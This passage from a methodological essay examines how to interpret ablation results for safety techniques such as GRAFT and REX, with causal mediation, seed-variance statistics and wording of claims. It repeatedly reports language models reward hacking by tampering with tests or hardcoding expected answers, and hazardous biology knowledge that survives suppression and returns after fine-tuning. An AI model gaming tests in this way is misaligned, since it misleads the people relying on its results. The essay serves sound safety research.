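Localization does not predict GRAFT's 0%, although that result looks like the best possible evidence for it. Suppose that everything learned from the cheating records had gone into FORGET, and that the kept weights had learned only from the honest records. The ablated model would then behave like the perfectly filtered one and cheat about 30% of the time when asked. At that rate, 99 tasks in a row without a cheat would be practically impossible, since 0 out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of at most about 3%. The kept weights must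 therefore differ from those of a model that never learned to cheat.

Displacement cannot account for the difference either, because it would leave the kept weights near the untrained model's 30%, and not below it.

Counter-adaptation could make the rate lower. Training on the labelled records pushes FORGET strongly towards cheating. More than half of the unlabelled records are honest, and with FORGET attached, the network would give honest actions too little probability. RETAIN could reduce that error by learning to oppose cheating. Alternatively, routed training may have made the model worse at following unusual instructions of any kind. Training on honest records alone did not do this, since the filtered model still complied about 30% of the time. Asking the ablated model for other odd but harmless behaviour would help separate these explanations. The ablated model solved as many tasks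 as the filtered one, and all its attempts were honest, so general damage is unlikely.

The researchers trained only one model per method, so another run might give a different figure, but the 8-billion-parameter experiment supports the same conclusion. Its ablated models cheated on 1.6% of puzzles, against 4.7% for the starting model, and on 0.4% when the researchers left out the anchor steps. Training on the programming problems therefore did not cause the fall below 4.7%. Part of that fall may have occurred because the models solved more puzzles and so had fewer occasions to cheat.

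### Hidden behind one number

Prompting a model is a weak test for a behaviour stored where no prompt can reach it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies this problem in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. In the main version, two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along one axis of the compressed space. The researchers trained the output for B to stay silent while holding the compression weights fixed.

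The researchers scored each network by the probability that an input containing B produces a higher B output than an input without it. After suppression, the average score over 100 networks was 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. They then restored a single number, the constant added to the B output before a threshold determines whether it switches on. The score rose to 0.815, so the signal for B had remained after suppression but was below the threshold.

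A second repair shows how a test for hidden behaviour can go wrong. The researchers replaced the output function with one that ignores the sign of the signal. The B output became much larger when B was present, but it was larger still when only A was present, and the network's output even indicated B on an empty input. The score was 0.159, far worse than chance. Anyone who tested only inputs containing B would have wrongly concluded that the feature had recovered.

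When the compressing weights could also change, restoring the constant no longer worked, and the score of a linear probe (a simple predictor trained on the four compressed numbers) fell to 0.511. A more flexible predictor still scored 0.722, so a failed recovery does not prove that no signal is left, although here a little added noise was enough to mask what remained.

Samanta and colleagues also found that training only the other 15 outputs weakened the signal for B, because B interfered with them, but only if B still occurred in the inputs. When they removed B from the inputs, the weights that carry it did not change. They caution that a large language model may not behave this way. If it does, training the kept weights on text that never involves a subject would create no pressure to remove what they encode about it.

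### What excision took and what stayed

REX depends partly on such fading. It trains the original experts on general text with the new experts switched off, which is meant to make the original experts' hazardous knowledge decay. Most of that knowledge remained. After relocation, Qwen3.5 scored 81.8% on WMDP-Bio with the new experts and 62.9% without them, so it kept two thirds of its margin above the 25% guessing level.

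The researchers therefore added a cleanup step using RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge in a trained model. They also fine-tuned several versions on 250 million tokens of instruction data with the life-science parts removed. All figures are WMDP-Bio scores measured with no new experts attached.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
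| Removed, then cleaned | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Removed, cleaned, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Original network, cleaned only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Original network, cleaned, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning on unrelated data returned the score almost exactly to its level after removal alone. Fine-tuning uncovered what the cleanup had hidden in the kept weights, but it did not restore what the removal had taken away. The cleanup lasted better on Gemma 4.

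The cleanup also widened the ablation gap. When the researchers put the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5, it scored 80.8%, close to the 81.8% from before the cleanup. But removing them now lowered the score by 48.4 points, up from 18.9. The new experts were the same in both measurements, and the gap grew because the kept weights had become worse at answering without them. A reader who saw only the 48.4-point drop might think that nearly all the knowledge was in the experts, although the kept weights could still regain 63%.

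*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports a lower figure in its abstract, 42.8% after fine-tuning. To get it, the researchers fine-tuned the cleaned network with the new experts attached, then removed them, so the experts absorbed much of what would otherwise have returned to the kept weights. A developer can do this before release, but people who download the network don't have the experts, so their fine-tuning is closer to the procedure that ended at 63.0%.

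### Relearning as a test

Fine-tuning can reveal what a network still retains, but only if the result is compared with that of a reference model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal comparison, in which the treated model and a filtered reference model are both fine-tuned on harmless data that contain none of the target material. The reference model should not recover the target, so if the treated model does, the knowledge must have been in its weights.

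Fine-tuning on unrelated data can restore what was erased. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation from networks in which researchers can follow every change. After they erased one concept, fine-tuning on others moved the weights almost straight back along the path the erasure had taken, which random drift would not do.

However, whether fine-tuning restores suppressed knowledge also depends on the data. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of relevant examples fully restored it, while irrelevant examples did not. Relevant examples could come from a different subject, since attacks on a model's biology knowledge also restored its knowledge of cybersecurity. Suppression may therefore persist after fine-tuning on one dataset but not another, and REX's 250 million tokens are far more data than a handful of examples.

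Relearning speed is another common measure. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret string that researchers had edited out of a model came back after one training step, while the unedited model needed two to reach the same level of confidence. The paper concludes that the edit had not removed the secret, which a probe could still read perfectly. The step count is weaker evidence than the probe result, because a model that had never seen the secret might also learn a single string in a few steps. SGTM and GRAM avoid this problem by fine-tuning filtered models in the same way.

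Slow relearning, as noted for SGTM, may only reflect general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran one attack on 11 treated versions of a language model. A version treated with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy on the forgotten material, while versions whose general abilities had collapsed regained little.

A relearning test would be especially useful for GRAFT's 32-billion-parameter model. If RETAIN learned to oppose cheating, some fine-tuning on neutral tasks might remove that opposition. If the cheating rate then rose towards the filtered model's 30%, that would suggest the kept weights had held nothing else about cheating. A rise towards 80%, the rate of the model trained without routing, would mean that they had also learned to cheat and that the opposition had hidden it.

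### Attaching the module elsewhere

Even if the kept weights hold none of the behaviour, the module may not contain it either, just as cutting a telephone cable ends a conversation that was never stored in the cable. To show that the module contains the behaviour, one has to attach the module to weights that lack the behaviour and see whether it appears.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, do this with individual components. They compare a language model with a version further trained to follow instructions. They copy the weights of one neuron or attention head from the trained version into the original and run it on the same input. They then measure how far this moves an internal state of the original towards the corresponding state of the trained version, along a direction associated with following the instruction.

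One task was to answer entirely in capital letters. Removing a few influential attention heads badly damaged the trained model's performance, but copying the same heads into the original model recovered little of it. Sun and colleagues infer that these heads collect and pass on a signal that other components produce. Removing certain neurons in early layers also damaged performance, but copying those neurons into the original model recovered much more. Ablation alone would have made the heads and neurons look similarly important, whereas the transplants indicated that the neurons stored what the training had added.

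The method needs two models of the same architecture, and the evidence covers six instructions for which the researchers could find a reliable internal direction. A failed transplant is also ambiguous, because the component may only relay information, or it may store part of a mechanism whose other part is in the weights trained alongside it. In the second case the behaviour still isn't localized in the component, because it also depends on those other weights.

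GRAFT allows a transplant with no extra work. Switching RETAIN off and leaving FORGET on gives the original frozen model plus FORGET. The frozen weights never changed, so they cannot have adapted to FORGET. By the end of training on the puzzle, the model cheated in this configuration and almost never cheated with RETAIN alone. This is good evidence that FORGET carries something that produces cheating by itself.

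FORGET probably carries a tendency to cheat more than the skill to do it. The starting model already cheated on 4.7% of puzzles, partly because the researchers had first trained it on examples that made such attempts more regular. A model that can write Python can also write a test that always passes, so FORGET only had to make the model do this more often.

The tendency extends to some new tasks. The researchers turned two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, into tasks with tests that a model could tamper with. On LeetCode, the starting model cheated on 11.5% of problems, the network with both adapters on 39.6%, and the ablated network on 9.9%. Cheating there usually meant writing the expected answers directly into the solution. This is not possible in the puzzle, so the adapter had learned something broader than replacing a test. On HumanEval the rates were 1.4%, 8.7%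 and 1.2%, with large differences between runs. However, FORGET made almost no difference to cheating in four of the five changed prompt formats. A claim that the module carries the behaviour therefore needs to specify which prompts it covers.

REX seems to pass this test even more impressively, since putting the new experts back raised Qwen3.5 from 32.4% to 80.8%. The researchers conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts, but the experts could restore much of the score without storing the answers. The cleanup changed only three of the network's 40 layers, where it scrambled the internal signals for biology text. Once the new experts are back, most biology text in those layers probably passes through them instead of the scrambled original ones, so the later layers, which the cleanup didn't change, receive a usable signal again.

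Two facts support this reading for at least part of the gain. Before the cleanup, the kept weights alone scored 62.9%, so the model could answer many of the questions without the new experts. The settings for this run also froze the new experts after copying, apart from a little random noise at the start. Relocation therefore trained the routing and the original experts, while the new experts learned nothing from the dangerous text. Whatever the new experts hold was copied from experts that are still in the network in weakened form. To distinguish storage from a detour, one could put the new experts back only in the three cleaned layers. If the score still rose to around 60%, the detour would explain most of the gain.

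### When a low score is enough

A developer may object that they deploy the ablated network, so if Y(0, 1) is low and the network performs its task, it doesn't matter where the behaviour was located before ablation.

Some deployments don't require knowing why the behaviour dropped. A company that runs the model on its own servers, allows no fine-tuning and receives prompts like those in its tests can compare methods by cheating and task performance after ablation. GRAFT's cheating rate of 1.6% is better than the reward penalty's 26% or more, whatever the explanation. If the kept weights learned to resist cheating, that is a further benefit. But the company needs to know that its count includes every form of cheating and that the model still works.

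The objection is weaker when conditions change after testing. The cleaned Qwen3.5 had a low Y(0, 1) of 32.4%, but ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it to 63.0%. Anyone who publishes a model's weights has to expect this kind of fine-tuning. Prompts can have a similar effect. A model made by training two adapters without routing and then removing one seldom cheated until someone asked it to. Performance on one task can also be a poor predictor of performance on another. On the LeetCode problems, the model trained with a reward penalty on the puzzle cheated about 39% of the time and the one trained without routing about 25%, compared with 9.9% for ablated GRAFT.

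The developer could sensibly measure Y(0, 1) again under each new condition, as the researchers did to obtain all these figures. But no developer can list every prompt, task and fine-tuning set in advance. Localization is supposed to justify confidence about untested conditions, so a claim of localization needs evidence beyond the original drop in behaviour.

An unexplained low score can also be undesirable. The prompt that asked Qwen3-32B for cheats described an authorized test in a sandbox, a job a company might well give a model. The ablated network did the tasks honestly instead of looking for flaws in the graders. As the GRAFT paper points out, such a model is not following its user's instructions, so anyone who wanted the graders checked would count the 0% as a fault.

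## Which training runs identify which quantity

Most of the evidence missing from an ablation has to come from further training runs. Each run in this table provides one more score, which lets us identify one or more effects.

| Run | What it adds | Extra cost | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | The starting score, Y(1, 1) | None | The test counts every form of the behaviour |
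| Ablated network | Ablation gap | One test | The test removes the module as deployment will |
| Same data, no module | Total effect and pure indirect effect | One training run | The two runs differ only in the module |
| Filtered data with the module, then ablated | What the target data taught the kept weights | One training run and reliable labels | The filter misses nothing, and any replacement text teaches nothing relevant |
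| Joint training without routing, then ablated | Effect of routing on the deployed model | One training run | All other settings are equal |
| Transplant | Pure direct effect, total indirect effect, interaction | One test, after the run without the module | The borrowed module can work with weights it never trained beside |
| Only the steps with the module off | What the other steps added to the deployed model | A shorter training run | Those steps keep their data, order and learning rates |

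A network trained on filtered data with the module attached is a better comparison than a filtered reference model, which never has a module, for finding out what the target data left in the kept weights. Removing the module reduces general skill by a similar amount in this network and in the one trained with the target data. In the additive network with inputs x and z, the ablated network without routing and the filtered reference model both scored 1, although half of the slope on z was still in the kept weights. A network trained on filtered data with the module would score 0.5 after the module was removed, and the difference of 0.5 is the slope on z that remained in the kept weights. With routing, both ablated networks score 0.5, and the difference is correctly zero.

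The run with only the module-off steps can change which part of training gets credit for an improvement. On the LeetCode problems, the ablated GRAFT model in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* passed 31.3% of the hidden tests on average, up from 28.7% for the starting model. Training on the module-off steps alone gave 46.4%, with about as little cheating. This is unsurprising because those steps used LeetCode problems, but it means that the rest of GRAFT's training did not improve performance there.

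The transplant completes the four-cell table. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) note in *Bounds for causal mediation effects* that one could in principle check the assumptions behind separable effects with a four-arm trial, in which some people receive the two components of a treatment at different settings. With a removable module, such a trial takes two training runs and four tests.

### How little the first two runs settle

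Suppose a developer has only the full and ablated scores, and the score is a rate between 0 and 1. GRAFT's cheating rates can serve as an example, 0.38 with the module and 0.016 without it, if one ignores that the first counts only replaced tests. The ablation gap is 0.364. The missing score, Y(0, 0), could be anything from 0 to 1, so:

- total effect = 0.38 − Y(0, 0), which lies between −0.62 and 0.38
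- pure indirect effect = 0.016 − Y(0, 0), which lies between −0.984 and 0.016

The ablated score does not appear in the first line, so the range for the total effect is as wide as it would be if the developer had tested only the full network. The interaction also depends on the transplanted network's score and could be anywhere from −0.636 to 1.364.

Studies of people usually have the reverse problem. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that randomizing a treatment identifies its total effect but gives only ranges for the direct and indirect effects.

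Assuming that an effect never goes in a certain direction can narrow such ranges. Suppose that having the module throughout never lowers the cheating rate, so Y(0, 0) is at most 0.38. Suppose also that training beside the module never raises the rate of the kept weights alone, so Y(0, 0) is at least 0.016. The total effect then lies between 0 and 0.364. Even under these strong assumptions, the module could have made no overall difference or could account for the whole drop.

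They may also be wrong. If the model that GRAFT trained without any remedy is a fair stand-in for Y(0, 0), the total effect is below −0.12, and the module reduced cheating even while it was attached.

### One network or an average over many

An ablation gap can be exact if a tester runs one saved network on a fixed list of prompts and always takes the most probable next token, because repeating the test gives the same scores with and without the module. Sampling the answers at random adds noise, which more samples reduce. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on short mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points.

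The total effect and the pure indirect effect compare separately trained networks, which differ even when the training procedure is the same. A random *seed*, the number from which a program derives its random choices, determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. An ablation gap can describe an artifact, but a claim about what training with a module does is about a procedure, so it needs an average over seeds.

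Sellam and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times with different seeds. They then tested each copy in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points. But the correlation between the system's errors and the real gender balance of occupations, a measure of gender bias, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Networks that score about the same on a general test can therefore differ greatly in a particular behaviour.

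Fixing only the starting weights or only the data order may not reduce seed noise much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models of 300 million parameters, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. According to earlier work it cites, a very small disturbance early in training is enough to produce most of the variation. Removing a module is a larger disturbance. A developer who reloads the same starting weights and data for the run without the module gets a well-defined effect for that run, but the seed noise probably won't cancel.

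Fine-tuning is also noisy. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 across five seeds on one language task, a standard deviation of about 4 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining the same adapter with a new seed produced about twice the variance implied by the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions. Because this spread appears even when only the seed changes, an effect has to be distinguishable from it.

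### Computing the uncertainty

Suppose a developer trains four networks with a module and four without it, and measures these cheating rates. The numbers are invented.

| | Four runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 40, 30, 44, 38 | 38 | 5.9 |
| The same networks, ablated | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Trained without the module | 46, 30, 22, 42 | 35 | 11.0 |

Both scores in the ablation gap come from the same network, so we first take the difference within each network. The differences are 38, 29, 41 and 36, with a standard deviation s of 5.1. The standard error of their mean is s/√n, or 2.5 for n = 4.

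The total effect and the pure indirect effect compare different networks, so the variances of both groups count:

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation gap | 36 | 2.5 | 28 to 44 |
| Total effect | 3 | 6.2 | −14 to 20 |
| Pure indirect effect | −33 | 5.5 | −51 to −15 |

The intervals use Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small number of runs. The developer can be confident about the gap and the sign of the pure indirect effect, but doesn't know whether the module raised or lowered cheating overall. The group without the module contributes the most uncertainty, so further runs should go there.

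Estimating the interaction requires a transplant for each pair of runs. Because the transplanted network shares a module with the run that supplied it, one should compute the interaction within each pair, then take the mean and standard error across pairs.

Published summaries sometimes allow a rough version of this calculation. On the LeetCode problems, GRAFT's mean cheating rate over eight runs was 39.6% before ablation (standard deviation 15.1 points) and 9.9% afterwards (standard deviation 1.0 points), a mean gap of 29.7 points. Whatever the correlation between the two scores, the standard deviation of the gap is between 14.1 and 16.1 points, so its standard error is between 5.0 and 5.7. A developer who trained only one network could easily have found a gap of 15 or 45 points.

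Studies of people often estimate an indirect effect as the product αγ of two coefficients from linear path analysis. *A cautionary note on the power of the test* gives the usual approximation for the product's variance, γ²Var(α) + α²Var(γ). Neither is needed with training runs, because each effect is a difference between measured scores. Fu notes that the difference avoids the bias that the product has when α and γ vary together across units.

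The formulas above don't account for the choice of test questions. The Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues, does. You resample both the seeds and the test questions with replacement, then recompute the effect. The spread over 1,000 such draws estimates the uncertainty. If both scores come from the same networks, as in an ablation, each draw uses the same seeds for both. If the networks were trained separately, you draw the two sets of seeds independently, which is cautious unless the two groups' errors are negatively correlated.

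Their example shows how much the second source of noise can matter. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias, each with 25 seeds, and found a difference of 0.064. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 with only the test items, and 0.132 with both. The method's mathematical justification assumes many seeds, so the method is only a rough guide with three or four.

### Dividing by a total effect near zero

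The *proportion mediated* is the share of the total effect that took the indirect route, calculated as the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the invented example it is −33/3, or −1,100%, and the ablation gap's share is 1,200%. If the total effect were 1 point instead of 3, the gap's share would be about 3,600%, and at −1 point it would be about −3,600%. All three values of the total effect are well within the interval.

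Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, simulated 10,000 datasets in which the direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. The true proportion mediated was −19, but the estimates ranged from about −13,800 to 24,300, with a median of −4.4. In an earlier simulation, cited in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, the proportion was unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people, and a study of training runs may have only eight runs.

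The ratio is less troublesome when the total effect is far from zero. In *Mediation analysis of gestational age, congenital heart defects, and infant birth-weight*, heart defects were associated with a 279-gram difference in birth weight, of which 113 grams, or 40.5%, was mediated by gestational age. Three methods gave similar 95% intervals, all between 32% and 49%. One of them, Fieller's method, accounts jointly for uncertainty in the numerator and denominator. Its interval is unbounded when the denominator is not statistically distinguishable from zero, as in the invented example, and this fairly reflects how little is then known about the ratio.

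Sium and colleagues propose two measures that stay between 0 and 1. The first is the size of the indirect effect as a share of the combined sizes of the direct and indirect effects, |indirect| / (|direct| + |indirect|). The second, the degree of suppression, is the share of that combined size that cancels out, 1 − |total| / (|direct| + |indirect|). In the invented example, the first is 33/69, or 48%, and the second is 1 − 3/69, or 96%. The second figure is useful because it shows that the small total is the sum of two large, opposing effects. But both measures still depend on the scale of the score and on which of the two splits of the total effect one uses. Reporting the effects themselves, with their intervals, avoids the problem.

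### The same contributions on two scales

The *log-odds* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 when p is 50%, and unlike a probability it has no upper or lower limit. Suppose a behaviour has log-odds of −2 in a network that never had the module. The module adds 4, and joint training's changes to the kept weights add another 4.

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
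| Never had the module, Y(0, 0) | −2 | 0.119 |
| Transplanted, Y(1, 0) | 2 | 0.881 |
| Ablated, Y(0, 1) | 2 | 0.881 |
| Full, Y(1, 1) | 6 | 0.998 |

In log-odds, the module contributes 4 of the 8 units whether or not the kept weights have changed, so there is no interaction. In probabilities, the total effect is 0.878. Removing the module from the full network lowers the probability by 0.117, or 13% of the total. Adding the module to the network that never had it raises the probability by 0.762, or 87%. These shares differ because probability cannot exceed 1. Once either contribution is in place, the probability is 0.881, and the other can raise it only slightly.

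For a rare behaviour the shares are reversed. If the baseline is −6 instead of −2 and the module still contributes 4 units, the four probabilities are 0.002, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.881. Removing the module now eliminates 87% of the total effect, and adding it alone produces 13%.

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the tests for interaction on three scales. With the probabilities in the table, the interaction is −0.645 on the difference scale, where 0 means no interaction. On the other two scales, where 1 means no interaction, it is 0.15 (ratio) and 1 (odds ratio).

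A developer who has to keep the rate of an unwanted act low should report probabilities, because users will experience the rate. Someone who wants to know whether the module and the kept weights work independently may learn more from log-odds. It is best to choose the scale before seeing the results, since someone choosing between 13% and 87% could favor the number they hoped for.

The average over seeds also depends on whether we average rates or log-odds. If one network shows a behaviour 50% of the time and another 99%, the average rate is 74.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 91%. In *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*, Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi (2026) found that effects computed on a model's internal scale were 3.4 to 3.8 times as large as the differences in probability they wanted, so they converted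 each prediction to a probability before averaging. Averaging log-odds also fails when a network never shows the behaviour, as with the GRAFT model that cheated on none of 99 tasks, because the log-odds of a zero rate is minus infinity.

### When a second full run costs too much

If the developer attached the module only for the last stage of training, the run without it can start from the checkpoint saved just before that stage. Comparing the two runs gives the total effect of the module's presence during that stage, rather than an approximation. If the module was there from the beginning, the developer of a very large model may have to use a substitute for the run without it.

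**Smaller models.** One can do every training run in the table on a small model and assume that the effects carry over to larger ones. But the effects can change with size. GRAFT's module-off steps, for example, mattered for the small model but not for Qwen3-8B. Seed noise changes with size too. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds and found that the larger models' predictions grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller models' never did. Using several small sizes is better than using one, because it at least shows how the effects change with size.

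**Adapters on a frozen base.** If only the module trains, the ablation gap equals the total effect and no second run is needed. If a second adapter trains beside it, as in GRAFT, the run without the module needs to train only that adapter. GRAFT's two adapters add about 0.7% to the parameters of Qwen3-8B, although every example still passes through the whole model. The results hold for the adapters. Extending them to a network in which all the weights train requires assuming that those weights would adapt to the module in the same way, even though they have far more freedom to adapt.

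The type of adapter also matters. The adapters in the GRAFT paper have separate neurons. The paper reports weaker localization with LoRA, a common design in which each adapter adds a correction to an existing weight matrix, and suggests that this is because two corrections to the same matrix add up. If each correction could take any value, every example without routing would change both identically, just as the two weights in the additive network received the same gradient.

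**Brief retraining after removal.** One can detach the module, train the kept weights a little longer on the same data, and use the result in place of Y(0, 0). This works in the additive network with equal learning rates, because the kept weight rises from 0.5 towards 1, the value it would have reached without the module. In general, it assumes that the kept weights can still reach the solution they would have found if trained without the module from the start. A similar assumption failed for the image classifiers that Yosinski and colleagues cut in two, where new upper layers could not relearn what the old ones had done. A quick recovery is more informative than a failure, because it shows that the remaining network can acquire the behaviour without the module. But it does not show whether the kept weights relearned the behaviour or already held it in a suppressed form.

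Sellam and colleagues provide an indirect test of this shortcut, because they changed the training data instead of removing a module. To reduce gender bias, they either trained BERT from scratch on text with some pronouns swapped, or trained finished models on such text for another 50,000 steps, 2.5% of a full run. Measured bias fell from 0.42 to 0.19 with full retraining and to 0.26 with the extra steps. The shorter method achieved about 70% of the reduction from full retraining, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant even with 25 seeds for each.

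### Wording the claim

Nguyen and colleagues advise researchers to choose the effect they want to learn about before asking whether their data identify it and how to estimate it. A claim about a module should likewise name the two networks it compares, the test and the number of runs. The following wordings use the invented figures where they apply. The others assume the result they state, and would need an estimate and an interval.

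| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Full and ablated scores of one network | "On these puzzles, removing the module from this network lowered the cheating rate from 40% to 2%." |
| The same scores from several runs | "Over four training runs, removing the module lowered the cheating rate by 36 points on average (95% interval 28 to 44)." |
| Runs without the module | "Networks that trained with the module and then lost it cheated 33 points less than networks that never had it (15 to 51). We could not tell whether the module changed cheating while it was attached." |
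| Runs without routing, then ablated | "Routing lowered the cheating rate of the ablated network." |
| Runs on filtered data with the module, then ablated | "We found no sign on this test that the cheating examples had taught the kept weights to cheat." |
| Transplants | "The module also causes cheating when we attach it to weights that trained without it." |
| The filtered runs and transplants, with tests of other skills, prompts that ask for cheating, and fine-tuning compared with a filtered reference model | "On the tasks, prompts and fine-tuning data we tried, cheating was localized in the module." |

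If any of the evidence comes from a substitute, the claim should include that fact, as in "In a model one tenth the size, networks that trained with the module and then lost it cheated less than networks that never had it."
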